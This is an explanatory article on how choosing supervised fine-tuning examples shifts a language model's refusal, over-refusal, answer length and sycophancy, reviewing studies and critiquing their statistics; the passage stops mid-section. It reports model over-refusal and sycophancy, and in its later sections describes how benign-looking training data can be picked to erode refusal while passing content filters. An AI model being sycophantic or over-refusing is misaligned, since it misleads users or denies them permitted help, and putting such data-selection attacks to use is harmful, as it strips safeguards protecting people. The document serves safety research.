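# How the choice of instruction data changes a fine-tuned model's behaviour

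## What it means to change only the choice of training examples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities. In SFT, a developer adjusts the parameters to make the responses in the pairs more probable. AI companies use SFT to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and their customers often fine-tune the assistant again for tasks such as legal drafting or customer service. Each response in the training data has a manner as well as content. It may be long or short, it may answer or decline, and it may correct a user's mistake or go along with it.

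Before training, a developer chooses which pairs to use from the candidate pool, the full set of pairs available. The selector is the rule that decides which pairs to keep, and the budget is the maximum number of examples or tokens to keep. Suppose two developers start with the same model and pool and train in the same way, but keep different pairs. How much can their models differ in how often they refuse harmful requests, how long their answers are and how readily they agree with users?

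### Why developers discard data

Pools can be very large. The SFT stage of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 2.1 million examples, according to the breakdown in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. Training on each example takes computation, and many examples add little. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three question-answering datasets and found that training on half of the data gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it. Much of the surplus consists of near-duplicates. In the filtering pipeline that the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes, deleting them removed more data than any other step.

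Some training examples make a model worse. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their selector to choose 10,000 examples from a noisy pool of 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's open Llama family on them. It averaged 45.1 on reasoning, knowledge and coding tests, compared with 40.2 for the same model trained on the whole pool.

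*Chasing Random* (2024) found that running a selector often took more compute than fine-tuning on the full dataset, and that the examples it chose could give worse results than a random sample. All of these comparisons judge a selector by task performance, so they don't show what else the selection changed about the model.

Selection methods can be very simple. The baselines in *DeGMatch* (2026) include choosing examples uniformly at random, keeping the longest ones, and keeping those to which the starting model assigns the lowest probability. Other baselines use a second model to grade each response for quality, or spread the selection across clusters of similar instructions.

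Under pure selection, every response the model trains on comes unchanged from an existing pool. Developers commonly combine selection with rewriting responses and adding new pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) added new function-calling data, replaced responses from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with responses from GPT-4.1, and then filtered and mixed the result. If the finished model had refused more often than its predecessor, nobody could have told from that alone which operation was responsible.

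### Selection as reweighting

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, which gave the idea its name, write selection as a change of weights in the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over all N examples in the pool

Here θ is the model's parameters and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the written response, so it is 0.11 for a response with probability 0.9 and 2.30 for one with probability 0.1. The weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to one. Training on the whole pool gives every example a weight of 1/N. A selector that keeps B examples gives each of them a weight of 1/B and every rejected example a weight of zero. Mixing datasets in chosen proportions fits the same formula, since showing an example twice doubles its weight.

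For example, a pool of 10,000 pairs might include 1,000 whose responses are refusals (10%), and a selector might keep 1,000 pairs, including 150 refusals (15%). Each remaining pair then has ten times its original weight, and refusals' share of the total weight rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The enrichment ratio is the new share divided by the old one, here 1.5. This can happen even if the selector wasn't looking for refusals. It may have favoured polite or carefully worded answers, and refusals tend to be both.

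What the model learns from this depends on where the extra refusals came from. Suppose all the refusals in the pool answer one kind of borderline question, which appears 2,000 times and is refused half the time. If the subset contains 200 such questions with 150 refusals, a model that fits it perfectly will refuse 75% of them, compared with 50% for a model that fits the pool perfectly. The selection has changed the response distribution that the model is trained to match. If the subset instead contains 300 such questions with 150 refusals, refusals still make up 15% of the data, but the refusal rate for these questions is 50%, as in the pool. A model that fits this subset perfectly would therefore refuse them as often as one that fits the pool.

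Real fine-tuning is far from a perfect fit. Training on one instruction also changes the model's responses to others, including instructions that are not in the data, so even the second subset could change its behaviour.

### What one training step does to another example

The gradient of the loss on an example is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply. Training takes a small step the opposite way. Write g for the gradient on the training example z, g′ for the gradient on some other example z′, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. The derivation has two parts:

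1. Training on z moves the parameters by −ηg.
2. For a small move d, the loss on z′ changes by about g′·d, the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Putting −ηg in place of d gives a change of about −η(g′·g).

So one step on z lowers the loss on z′ by roughly η times the dot product of their gradients. Learning z helps with z′ if the gradients point in broadly the same direction and hurts if they point in opposing directions. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this estimate to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. A selector can also use it to rank a pool of examples, which is the idea behind gradient matching.

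Suppose a model has only two parameters. Let z′ be a harmful request paired with a refusal, with gradient (2, 1), and let the learning rate η be 0.01. If training example a has gradient (3, −1), its dot product with the gradient of z′ is 6 − 1 = 5, so a step on a lowers the loss on the refusal by about 0.05 and makes the refusal more probable. If example b has gradient (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, so a step on b raises that loss by about 0.01. Both examples can have these effects without mentioning anything harmful.

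When the model trains on batches, each step follows the average gradient. With equal numbers of a and b, the average is (1, 0), and the loss on the refusal falls by 0.02. With one a for every nine b, the average is (−0.6, 0.8), and the loss rises by 0.004. Changing the proportions of the same two examples therefore reverses their effect on refusal. Zeng and colleagues give the general form of this result, which is that over one step, the difference in behaviour between two selections depends on the difference between their average gradients. Two subsets can therefore produce equal accuracy on a task but different refusal behaviour.

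The rule is reliable for a single small step. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes at each step in a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. The rule is less reliable over a whole training run, because the gradients change as the parameters move. Suppose the loss on z′ is half the sum of the squared parameters and the model starts at (2, 1), where the gradient is (2, 1) and the loss is 2.5. One step on a, with η at 0.01, lowers the loss by 0.0495, very close to the predicted 0.05. A hundred such steps in the same direction move the parameters to (−1, 2), where the loss is 2.5 again, whereas multiplying the first-step prediction by a hundred gives a fall of 5.

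Language models bring complications of their own:

- Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the step using past gradients, so the plain dot product is no longer the right formula. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, derive a version for Adam.
- The usual loss averages over the tokens of a response, which gives long responses smaller gradients. Xia and colleagues found that the raw dot product then heavily favours short examples, and they compare only the directions of the gradients.
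- Each token of a response depends on the tokens before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restricts a related one-step analysis to the first token for this reason.
- Later gradients depend on the data already used, so a selector that wants to score examples for the whole run needs to know its own choice in advance. Summing over a few saved copies of the model is the practical way round, at some cost in accuracy, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

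*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) builds on an analysis by Ren and Sutherland, who found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model fine-tunes. This is some evidence that the dot product remains useful during fine-tuning, though it is best read as a guide to which examples push which way, not as a forecast of the size of the final change.

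### What has to stay fixed

To attribute a difference in behaviour to the choice of examples, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same: the starting model, the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the maximum length of an example, the number of updates and the settings for generating test answers. The amount of data must also stay the same, but this is harder because "the same amount" has two meanings.

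When selectors choose responses of different average lengths, an experiment cannot equalize response tokens, distinct examples and repetitions all at once. Li and colleagues had every selector choose 10,000 examples. Average response length in the resulting subsets ranged from 115 to 317 tokens, so one model trained on about 1.15 million response tokens per pass and another on 3.17 million. If both were limited to 1.15 million tokens, the selector with the long responses could keep only about 3,600 examples. With 64 examples per update, one pass over them would take 57 updates instead of 156, and matching the number of updates would require showing each example almost three times.

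Zeng and colleagues use the same number of tokens from each dataset, so that wordier data don't get more computation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, use the same number of examples, 14,624 from each of two datasets. Neither choice is wrong, but an effect that appears under only one of them may be due to the amount of data rather than the choice of examples.

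The model trained on selected examples is compared with a random baseline, a model trained in the same way on a random subset of the same size. The starting model is a poor reference because fine-tuning on almost any data changes behaviour somewhat. A random subset has, on average, the same mix of examples as the pool, so comparing against it isolates the selector's effect. Pandia and colleagues checked the mix by sorting examples into clusters. At every budget, random subsets matched the full data's spread across clusters more closely than subsets chosen by any difficulty-based selector they tested. Behavioural drift is the difference in measured behaviour between the selected model and the random baseline.

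A random subset matches its pool only on average, and a small one can differ noticeably by chance. If 10% of the pool is refusals, the share in a random draw of 1,000 examples will usually be within a percentage point or two of 10%, and will almost never reach 15%. A draw of 100 will contain 15 or more refusals about one time in fourteen, so an experiment on small subsets needs several random draws.

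A stricter baseline also matches the composition of the selected data. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that use tools, includes a random subset with the same mix of source datasets, tools, numbers of tool calls and lengths as the selected data. The mix can account for whatever part of the gap this subset closes. But if a selector changes behaviour precisely by favouring long answers, matching on length removes the effect under study.

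Training also involves chance, because each run shuffles its data and sets some initial values at random. A number called the seed fixes that randomness. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times, changing only the seed. The share of harmful requests fulfilled varied most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes over its data, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers. For a model like this, a nine-point gap between two selectors with one run each would be very weak evidence that the selectors differ.

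### How researchers measure the behaviour

To measure refusal, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a second model, the judge, label each response. The share of requests that the model answers is its harmful compliance, which many papers call attack success rate. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. Its makers trained a small language model on 2,640 hand-labelled responses to act as the judge.

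A model that refused everything would score perfectly on such a list, so a second list has to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. To measure sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, Zeng and colleagues count how often a model goes along with false premises and leading opinions. They acknowledge that such prompts cover only part of the behaviour. Length is easier to measure, by counting tokens.

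Safety scores are less reliable than they look, because they depend on the judge and the set of requests used. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored the same answers with the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures compliance, and with Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can answer a bad request without saying anything dangerous. For the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored as safer than before on one set of requests and less safe on another.

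Their oddest result came from models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, which answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. Using the same judge for models trained on selected and random data does not fully solve this problem, because a selection method that changes the format of the answers may also change the judge's errors, so someone has to read a sample of the outputs.

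### Harmless data and weaker refusal

Interest in which training examples cause which behaviours goes back largely to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

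| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After one pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Nobody had set out to weaken refusal with these data. The effect depended partly on the training settings. On Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the Llama model's refusals more, which is one reason later comparisons between datasets have to hold both settings constant.

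In 2025, Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, whatever the data. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself. Training that model on its own answers raised harmful compliance far less than training it on the original answers. The experiment rewrote answers rather than selecting examples, but it suggests that most of the increase comes from the content or format of the responses.

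Qi and colleagues had already inferred that if ordinary data weaken refusal by accident, an attacker might look for the harmless examples that weaken it most, which would pass a filter that screens training data for harmful content. They could not identify those examples from their experiments, because each run used a whole dataset.

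## Choosing examples by loss, quality or diversity

To find out what a selector does to a model's behaviour, researchers have to train on different parts of the same pool. Zeng and colleagues did so with about 300,000 instruction-response pairs and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Each selector could keep between 1% and 25% of the pool, counted in tokens. They trained on each subset with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and used three seeds. They compared five ways of choosing:

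- Random selection is the baseline.
- Loss selection keeps the pairs whose responses the model predicts worst, on the theory that it has most to learn from them.
- Quality selection keeps the responses that receive the highest grades.
- Diversity selection keeps pairs that differ from one another in meaning, so that a small subset still covers many topics.
- Alignment-aware selection (AAS), their own method, starts from the quality grades but tries to keep traits such as long answers and refusals about as common as they are in the pool.

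They then measured eight behaviours: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal, answer length, truthfulness, sycophancy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The whole procedure, which they call Alignment Drift Auditing (ADA), also includes labelling the selected examples to see which traits each selector favoured.

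Zeng and colleagues argue that data selection produces some of the effects that developers usually credit to preference optimisation, a later stage that trains a model on comparisons between answers. *Value Drifts* (2025), an independent study of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, gives some support for treating SFT as the formative stage. It found that SFT generally sets a model's values and that preference optimisation rarely changes them afterwards.

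Zeng and colleagues' algorithm scores the pool once, using the starting model, and selects the whole subset before training begins. The paper's title, however, refers to online selection, in which a selector rescores examples as the model learns. Scoring once makes the comparison simpler, because nothing that happens in training can affect which examples the model sees. The comparison doesn't show whether rescoring during training would change behaviour more or less.

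### What counts as quality

Quality, unlike loss, has no exact definition and depends on the grader. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) relied largely on their own judgement to assemble 1,000 pairs, taking most from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing some themselves. They then fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs. Human raters tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

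LIMA argues that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, its first training on raw text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a format and a style. If that is right, choosing the 1,000 fine-tuning examples largely meant choosing the model's style. Some of the quality rules selected for style directly, such as those that removed Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 characters or written in the first person. The researchers also wrote 13 examples that wholly or partly refuse a harmful instruction. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

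In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples, out of 52,002, that scored at least 4.5. With the same training script, these examples produced a better model than either the full dataset or a random subset of equal size, as judged by GPT-4 on four sets of test instructions.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that their filter removed a disproportionate share of the coding examples. It kept 17.7% of all examples but only 85 of the 718 about coding, or 11.8%, which gives coding an enrichment ratio of 0.67. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the original Alpaca model on 22 of 29 skills but had no advantage on the other seven, which included coding. Nobody had asked ChatGPT to judge how much coding the data should contain. Later selectors tried to prevent such gaps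 by scoring more than one property. For example, the selector in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) combines complexity, quality and diversity.

### Do quality graders favour long answers?

Models that judge answers tend to prefer longer ones regardless of quality, according to *OffsetBias* (2024). When an instruction asks for a summary but includes no text to summarise, a good response points out the omission, but judge models also often prefer a response that invents the missing text and summarises it. A selector with that preference would favour training examples that go along with the user's mistake.

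The evidence from Alpaca is more mixed. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT had given most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses a grade of 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus cut-off, so it wasn't simply rewarding length. They also trained three models on the 1,000 examples with the highest grades. Compared with training on the whole of Alpaca, this made two of the models' answers to a standard set of test instructions 27% and 12% longer, and the third's 3% shorter. Training on the 1,000 longest responses made answers two to three times as long as training on the whole dataset did.

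Choosing examples by length alone favours a particular kind of task. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) also selected the longest responses in Alpaca, and 70% of the chosen instructions asked the model to "write", "generate", "create" or "compose" something.

There may be good reason to prefer fuller answers. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted two datasets by four simple measures, cut each ordering into thirds with equal numbers of tokens and trained two models on each third. The ratio of response length to prompt length was the most consistent predictor of how well a model learned to predict unseen responses. They suggest that examples with a high ratio contain more of what the model trains on, because in SFT the learning signal comes mainly from the response. The result is tentative because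 they used one seed and mostly measured prediction.

Examples with a high ratio also aren't necessarily long. In one of the datasets, 85.5% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the shortest third by total length (prompt plus response). This matters when comparing studies, because "favours length" can refer to either the ratio or the total length.

Selecting examples by probability can also favour certain lengths. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined selectors that keep the reasoning examples to which a model assigns the highest probability. The responses they kept averaged about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for those they rejected. This was mainly due to the length of the individual reasoning steps, as total length by itself slightly favoured longer responses. Loss selection picks improbable responses, so it could unintentionally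 favour long ones.

### Similar accuracy, different refusals

At a budget of 10% of the pool's tokens, Zeng and colleagues report these averages over three seeds:

| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal | Answer length in tokens | Truthfulness | Sycophancy errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 42.1 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
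| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 42.8 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 42.6 | 25.4 |
| AAS | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 190 | 42.9 | 25.2 |

Truthfulness here is the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Higher is better for truthfulness and the task score, and lower is better for sycophancy errors.

Loss and quality selection finished within 0.8 points of each other on the task score, but loss selection made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and quality selection made it refuse more. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the loss-selected model would fail to refuse about 231 and the quality-selected model about 149. However, the quality-selected model also refused 50% more harmless requests than the random baseline did. Both selection methods made answers longer and more often sycophantic.

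A judge also compared each model's answers with the random baseline's, and preferred the quality-selected model's answers 56.2% of the time. *OffsetBias* reports that judges tend to favour longer answers, but the quality-selected model's extra 23 tokens per answer probably don't explain this result, because the AAS model won 56.1% of the time with answers only six tokens longer than the baseline's.

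The table in the paper gives a spread across seeds for the task score (0.3 to 0.5 points) but for none of the behaviours, so readers can't judge how likely it is that the differences in behaviour are due to chance. The table also leaves out jailbreak resistance and calibration, although the paper reports that loss selection weakened jailbreak resistance.

Zeng and colleagues test significance with a bootstrap. For each behaviour, they take the three differences between the selected model and the random model with the same seed, draw three of them at random with replacement, and average the draws. They repeat this 10,000 times and count a behaviour as changed if the middle 95% of the averages excludes zero.

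This doesn't work well with three seeds. Resampling three differences can produce only ten distinct combinations, however many times it is repeated. The chance of drawing the smallest difference all three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which exceeds the 2.5% cut off at each end of the interval. The interval therefore always runs from the smallest difference to the largest, and it excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign. For a selector with no effect, that happens one time in four, so testing eight behaviours should give about two false positives per selector. Zeng and colleagues correct for testing several behaviours at once, but the correction can't help much, because when all three differences have the same sign, so does every resampled average, and the result looks highly significant.

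So the test the paper describes is much weaker than a 95% interval suggests. The 8.2-point gap between loss and quality selection is large enough that it may well be real, but the published figures aren't enough to show that it is.

### From the selected data to the behaviour

Zeng and colleagues also labelled the data, and argue that the mixture of traits in a subset predicts the direction of the change in behaviour. The table shows their enrichment ratios beside the change in the related behaviour, relative to the random baseline. Premise agreement means the response accepts an assumption built into the user's question.

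| Selector | Long answers | Change in length | Premise agreement | Change in sycophancy errors | Refusal markers | Change in over-refusal | Change in refusal of harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 1.68 | +23 tokens | 1.22 | +2.1 | 1.47 | +4.8 | +3.9 |
| Loss | 1.42 | +18 tokens | 1.31 | +3.8 | 1.25 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| AAS | 1.12 | +6 tokens | 1.04 | +0.5 | 1.05 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
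| Diversity | 1.07 | +5 tokens | 1.06 | +0.7 | 1.03 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

The more a selector favours long answers, the longer the model's answers become. Likewise, the more it favours premise agreement, the more sycophantic the model becomes, and the more it favours refusal markers, the more the model over-refuses. Only four selectors were compared, and none made any of these traits rarer than in the pool, so the results can't show whether selecting fewer refusals would reduce over-refusal.

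Refusal of harmful requests is a serious exception to this pattern, because it is the behaviour that matters most for safety. Selecting examples by loss made refusals 25% more common in the data, yet the model refused fewer harmful requests.

The starting model already refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so it assigns low probability to examples that do the reverse. Loss selection may therefore favour refusals of harmless requests and answers to requests that the model would have refused. Training on these examples could make refusals more common overall while teaching the model to refuse the wrong requests. This would explain both the rise in over-refusal and the fall in refusal of harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues could test this explanation by counting refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, since a single refusal ratio combines the two.

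The ratios also depend on automatic labels. A small classifier labels refusals, expressions of uncertainty and premise agreement, and a language model decides the doubtful cases. Agreement with human labels ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Zeng and colleagues correct for the remaining errors with a standard formula:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

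Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 5% of ordinary answers as refusals and misses 10% of real refusals. If it finds refusals in 10% of the pool and 14% of the subset, the observed ratio is 1.4. Correcting for these errors gives shares of 5.9% and 10.6%, a ratio of 1.8. The correction assumes that the classifier has the same error rates in the subset as in the pool, which may not hold when a selector deliberately picks unusual responses.

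### Drift at larger budgets

Zeng and colleagues summarise the changes in all eight behaviours with a drift score. For each behaviour, they take the difference from the random model and divide it by the standard deviation of the random model's results across seeds, which measures how much those results vary by chance. The drift score is the overall size of these eight numbers, so the random baseline scores zero.

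| Selector | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget | 25% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Quality | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AAS | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Drift falls as the budget grows. This is expected, since a selector that keeps 1% of the pool can make a rare trait up to 100 times as common, while one that keeps 25% can make it at most four times as common. The benefit of selection also shrinks. Quality selection beat random selection on the task score by 4.6 points at the smallest budget and by 2.1 points at the largest.

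The drift scores are hard to reconcile with their definition. The usual way to get the overall size of several numbers is to square them, add the squares and take the square root, so no single number can exceed the result. At the 10% budget, loss selection has a drift score of 0.42, and harmful refusal falls by 4.3 points. That fall can be at most 0.42 standard deviations, so the standard deviation must be at least 10.2 points. If the squares were averaged instead of added, it would still have to be at least 3.6 points.

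Other entries imply stranger results. Quality selection has a score of 0.36 and raised over-refusal by 4.8 points, so over-refusal in the random runs would need a standard deviation of at least 13 points around an average of 9.6%. Average answer length would need a standard deviation of about 64 tokens around an average of 184. By comparison, harmful compliance varied by no more than nine points over five seeds in the most variable model that Fraser and colleagues trained.

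If the noise were that large, the average of three runs would be uncertain by about six points, and most of the differences in refusal could be chance. But then the selectors would be unlikely to come out in the same order at all four budgets, as they did. Zeng and colleagues probably calculated the scores differently from how they define them. The ordering may still be informative, but 0.42 can't be a multiple of the noise between seeds.

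The selectors ranked in the same order whether the judge was a rule-based classifier, a language model or a combination of the two. This makes it less likely that one judge's errors explain the ranking, but changing the judge doesn't test whether retrained models would behave the same way.

### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle behaviour

The theoretical part of the paper starts from the one-step argument in the previous section, that two selections differ in their effect on behaviour according to the difference between their average gradients. Zeng and colleagues write this as

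change in behaviour ≈ −η J (ḡ₁ − ḡ₀)

where η is the learning rate, ḡ₁ and ḡ₀ are the average gradients of the selected and random data, and J is a table with one row for each of the eight behaviours and one column for each parameter. Each entry of J gives the rate at which a behaviour changes as that parameter increases. The error in the approximation is at most proportional to η².

They propose that two selectors can reach the same task loss and still produce different behaviour. For example, suppose a model has two parameters. Task loss depends only on the first, and the refusal rate rises by 100 percentage points for each unit increase in the second. The average gradient is (−2, 1) on one selector's data and (−2, −1) on the other's. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on either raises the first parameter by 0.02, so task loss changes by the same amount. But the step on the first selector's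 data lowers the second parameter by 0.01, which lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point, while the step on the other's raises the refusal rate by one point.

A task test constrains only some combinations of a real model's many parameters. It would be surprising if none of the other combinations affected refusal, so the proposition is almost certainly true of real models. However, it can't be used to predict how large the difference will be after hundreds of steps.

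To connect gradients with enrichment, Zeng and colleagues add an assumption. They divide the pool into groups that share a trait, such as refusals or long answers, and assume that the gradients in each group cluster around the group's average. A selector can then change the overall average gradient mainly by changing how much of the data comes from each group. The result is an upper limit on drift:

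size of drift ≤ η ‖J‖ Σₖ Δₖ ‖ḡₖ‖ + Cη(τ + η)

Here Δₖ is the change in group k's share of the data, ‖ḡₖ‖ is the size of its average gradient, and ‖J‖ measures how strongly parameter changes can affect behaviour. The last term accounts for variation within groups, where τ is the most that this variation can shift the average gradient and C is a constant.

For example, suppose refusals make up 10% of a random subset. Their average gradient has size 3, and the other examples' average gradient has size 1. Raising refusals to 15% changes both shares by 0.05, so the sum is 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.2. Raising them to 30% instead changes both shares by 0.2 and gives a sum of 0.8, so the upper limit on drift from this source is four times as high.

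The formula limits the size of the change but doesn't show its direction, because every quantity in the sum is positive. The claim that enrichment predicts whether a behaviour will increase or decrease therefore rests on the measured results, which support it except for refusal of harmful requests.

The clustering assumption is also doubtful for the selector that caused the exception. Loss selection picks examples that are unusual to the model, including ones that are unusual within their group. If it replaces refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of harmless medical questions, the share of refusals stays the same but the model learns something quite different. The first term of the formula is then zero, and all of the drift comes from the scatter within the group. Zeng and colleagues say that their gradient measurements verify the assumption, but the measurement they describe compares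 each group's average with the overall update, so it doesn't show how much the examples within a group differ.

### Matching the traits in the pool

If differences in the shares of traits cause drift, a selector can avoid drift by keeping each trait's share of the subset close to its share of the pool. AAS therefore starts with the quality grades and subtracts a penalty based on the gap between these shares. The traits fall into five families: length and structure, refusal, expressions of uncertainty, handling of the user's assumptions, and subject area.

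AAS kept nearly all of the gain in task score from quality selection (71.4 compared with 71.6), while over-refusal fell from 14.4% to 10.5% and answer length from 207 tokens to 190. Most of the benefit of choosing good examples apparently doesn't depend on choosing long or cautious ones.

Zeng and colleagues tested parts of the penalty separately by adding them to quality selection. Length drift is their measure of the increase in answer length.

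| Version | Task score | Length drift | Drift score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality selection alone | 71.6 | 12.3 | 0.36 |
| With balanced topics | 71.5 | 10.8 | 0.29 |
| With balanced style | 71.4 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| With balanced refusals | 71.3 | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| Full AAS | 71.4 | 3.1 | 0.13 |

Balancing topics had little effect on length, so quality selection doesn't produce longer answers merely by picking subjects that need them. Balancing refusals halved the length drift, which is more puzzling because it doesn't limit length directly. The graders may have favoured long, carefully explained refusals, in which case removing the surplus refusals would shorten the data.

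The drift scores, 0.13 for AAS and 0.19 for plain diversity selection, overstate the advantage of AAS. It moved slightly further from the random baseline than diversity selection did on three of the five behaviours in the results table (over-refusal, length and truthfulness). Its lower score must come from the other behaviours or from how the score weights each behaviour. The two methods differ more clearly in task score, where AAS was two points ahead.

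AAS also ignores how traits combine, because it matches the share of each trait separately. A pool of 1,000 examples might contain 100 questions about dangerous subjects, 90 refused and ten answered, and ten refused questions about cooking, with no other refusals. A subset of 100 could include the ten answered dangerous questions and the ten refused cooking questions, but no other refusals or dangerous questions. Dangerous subjects and refusals would each make up 10% of both sets, so the penalty for these two traits would be zero. A model trained on the subset would learn to refuse the wrong requests. Matching pairs of traits would solve this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and a small subset can't match them all.

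### An independent test of quality scores

Zeng and colleagues used a single starting model, and they say the experiment needs repeating on others before anyone draws broad conclusions about a selector. An earlier study offers a partial comparison. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues scored medical instructions with five reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. For each reward model, they fine-tuned Llama 3 separately on the 4,000 highest-scoring and the 4,000 lowest-scoring examples. They then measured harmful compliance with 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 disguised by jailbreaks.

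The high-scoring examples always gave the safer model. This result, from a different dataset and different graders, agrees with the finding that selecting for quality increases refusal of harmful requests. But the experiment had no random baseline, so it can't show whether high-scoring examples protect the model's refusals or low-scoring ones damage them. It also didn't match the number of response tokens. The models' safety varied with the reward model used, and the reward models often ranked different examples in the top 4,000.

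In another experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite the medical answers as structured lists without changing their meaning. Llama 3 gave unsafe responses to 15.3% of the plain harmful questions after training on the original answers, and to 4.5% after training on the rewritten ones. Yet four of the five reward models scored most of the rewritten answers lower than the originals. A developer who used one of those four to choose between the two versions would usually have kept the originals, which weakened refusal more.

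## One hundred harmless examples that weaken refusal

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) took up the question that Qi and colleagues had left open. Their paper, *What is in Your Safe Data?*, was the first to show that some examples in a single harmless dataset weaken refusal far more than others. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 Alpaca examples. The model complied with 13.0% of harmful requests after training on randomly chosen examples, and with 71.0% after training on examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data.

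Before selecting examples, they used keywords to remove malicious requests and apparent refusals from the pool. Unlike the pools used by the selectors in the previous section, theirs therefore contained almost no refusals, so the difference between the two subsets must lie in ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

### Measuring resemblance to harmful data

He et al. ranked the pool in two ways. Both start from a reference set of ten requests about illegal activities, each paired with an answer that complies.

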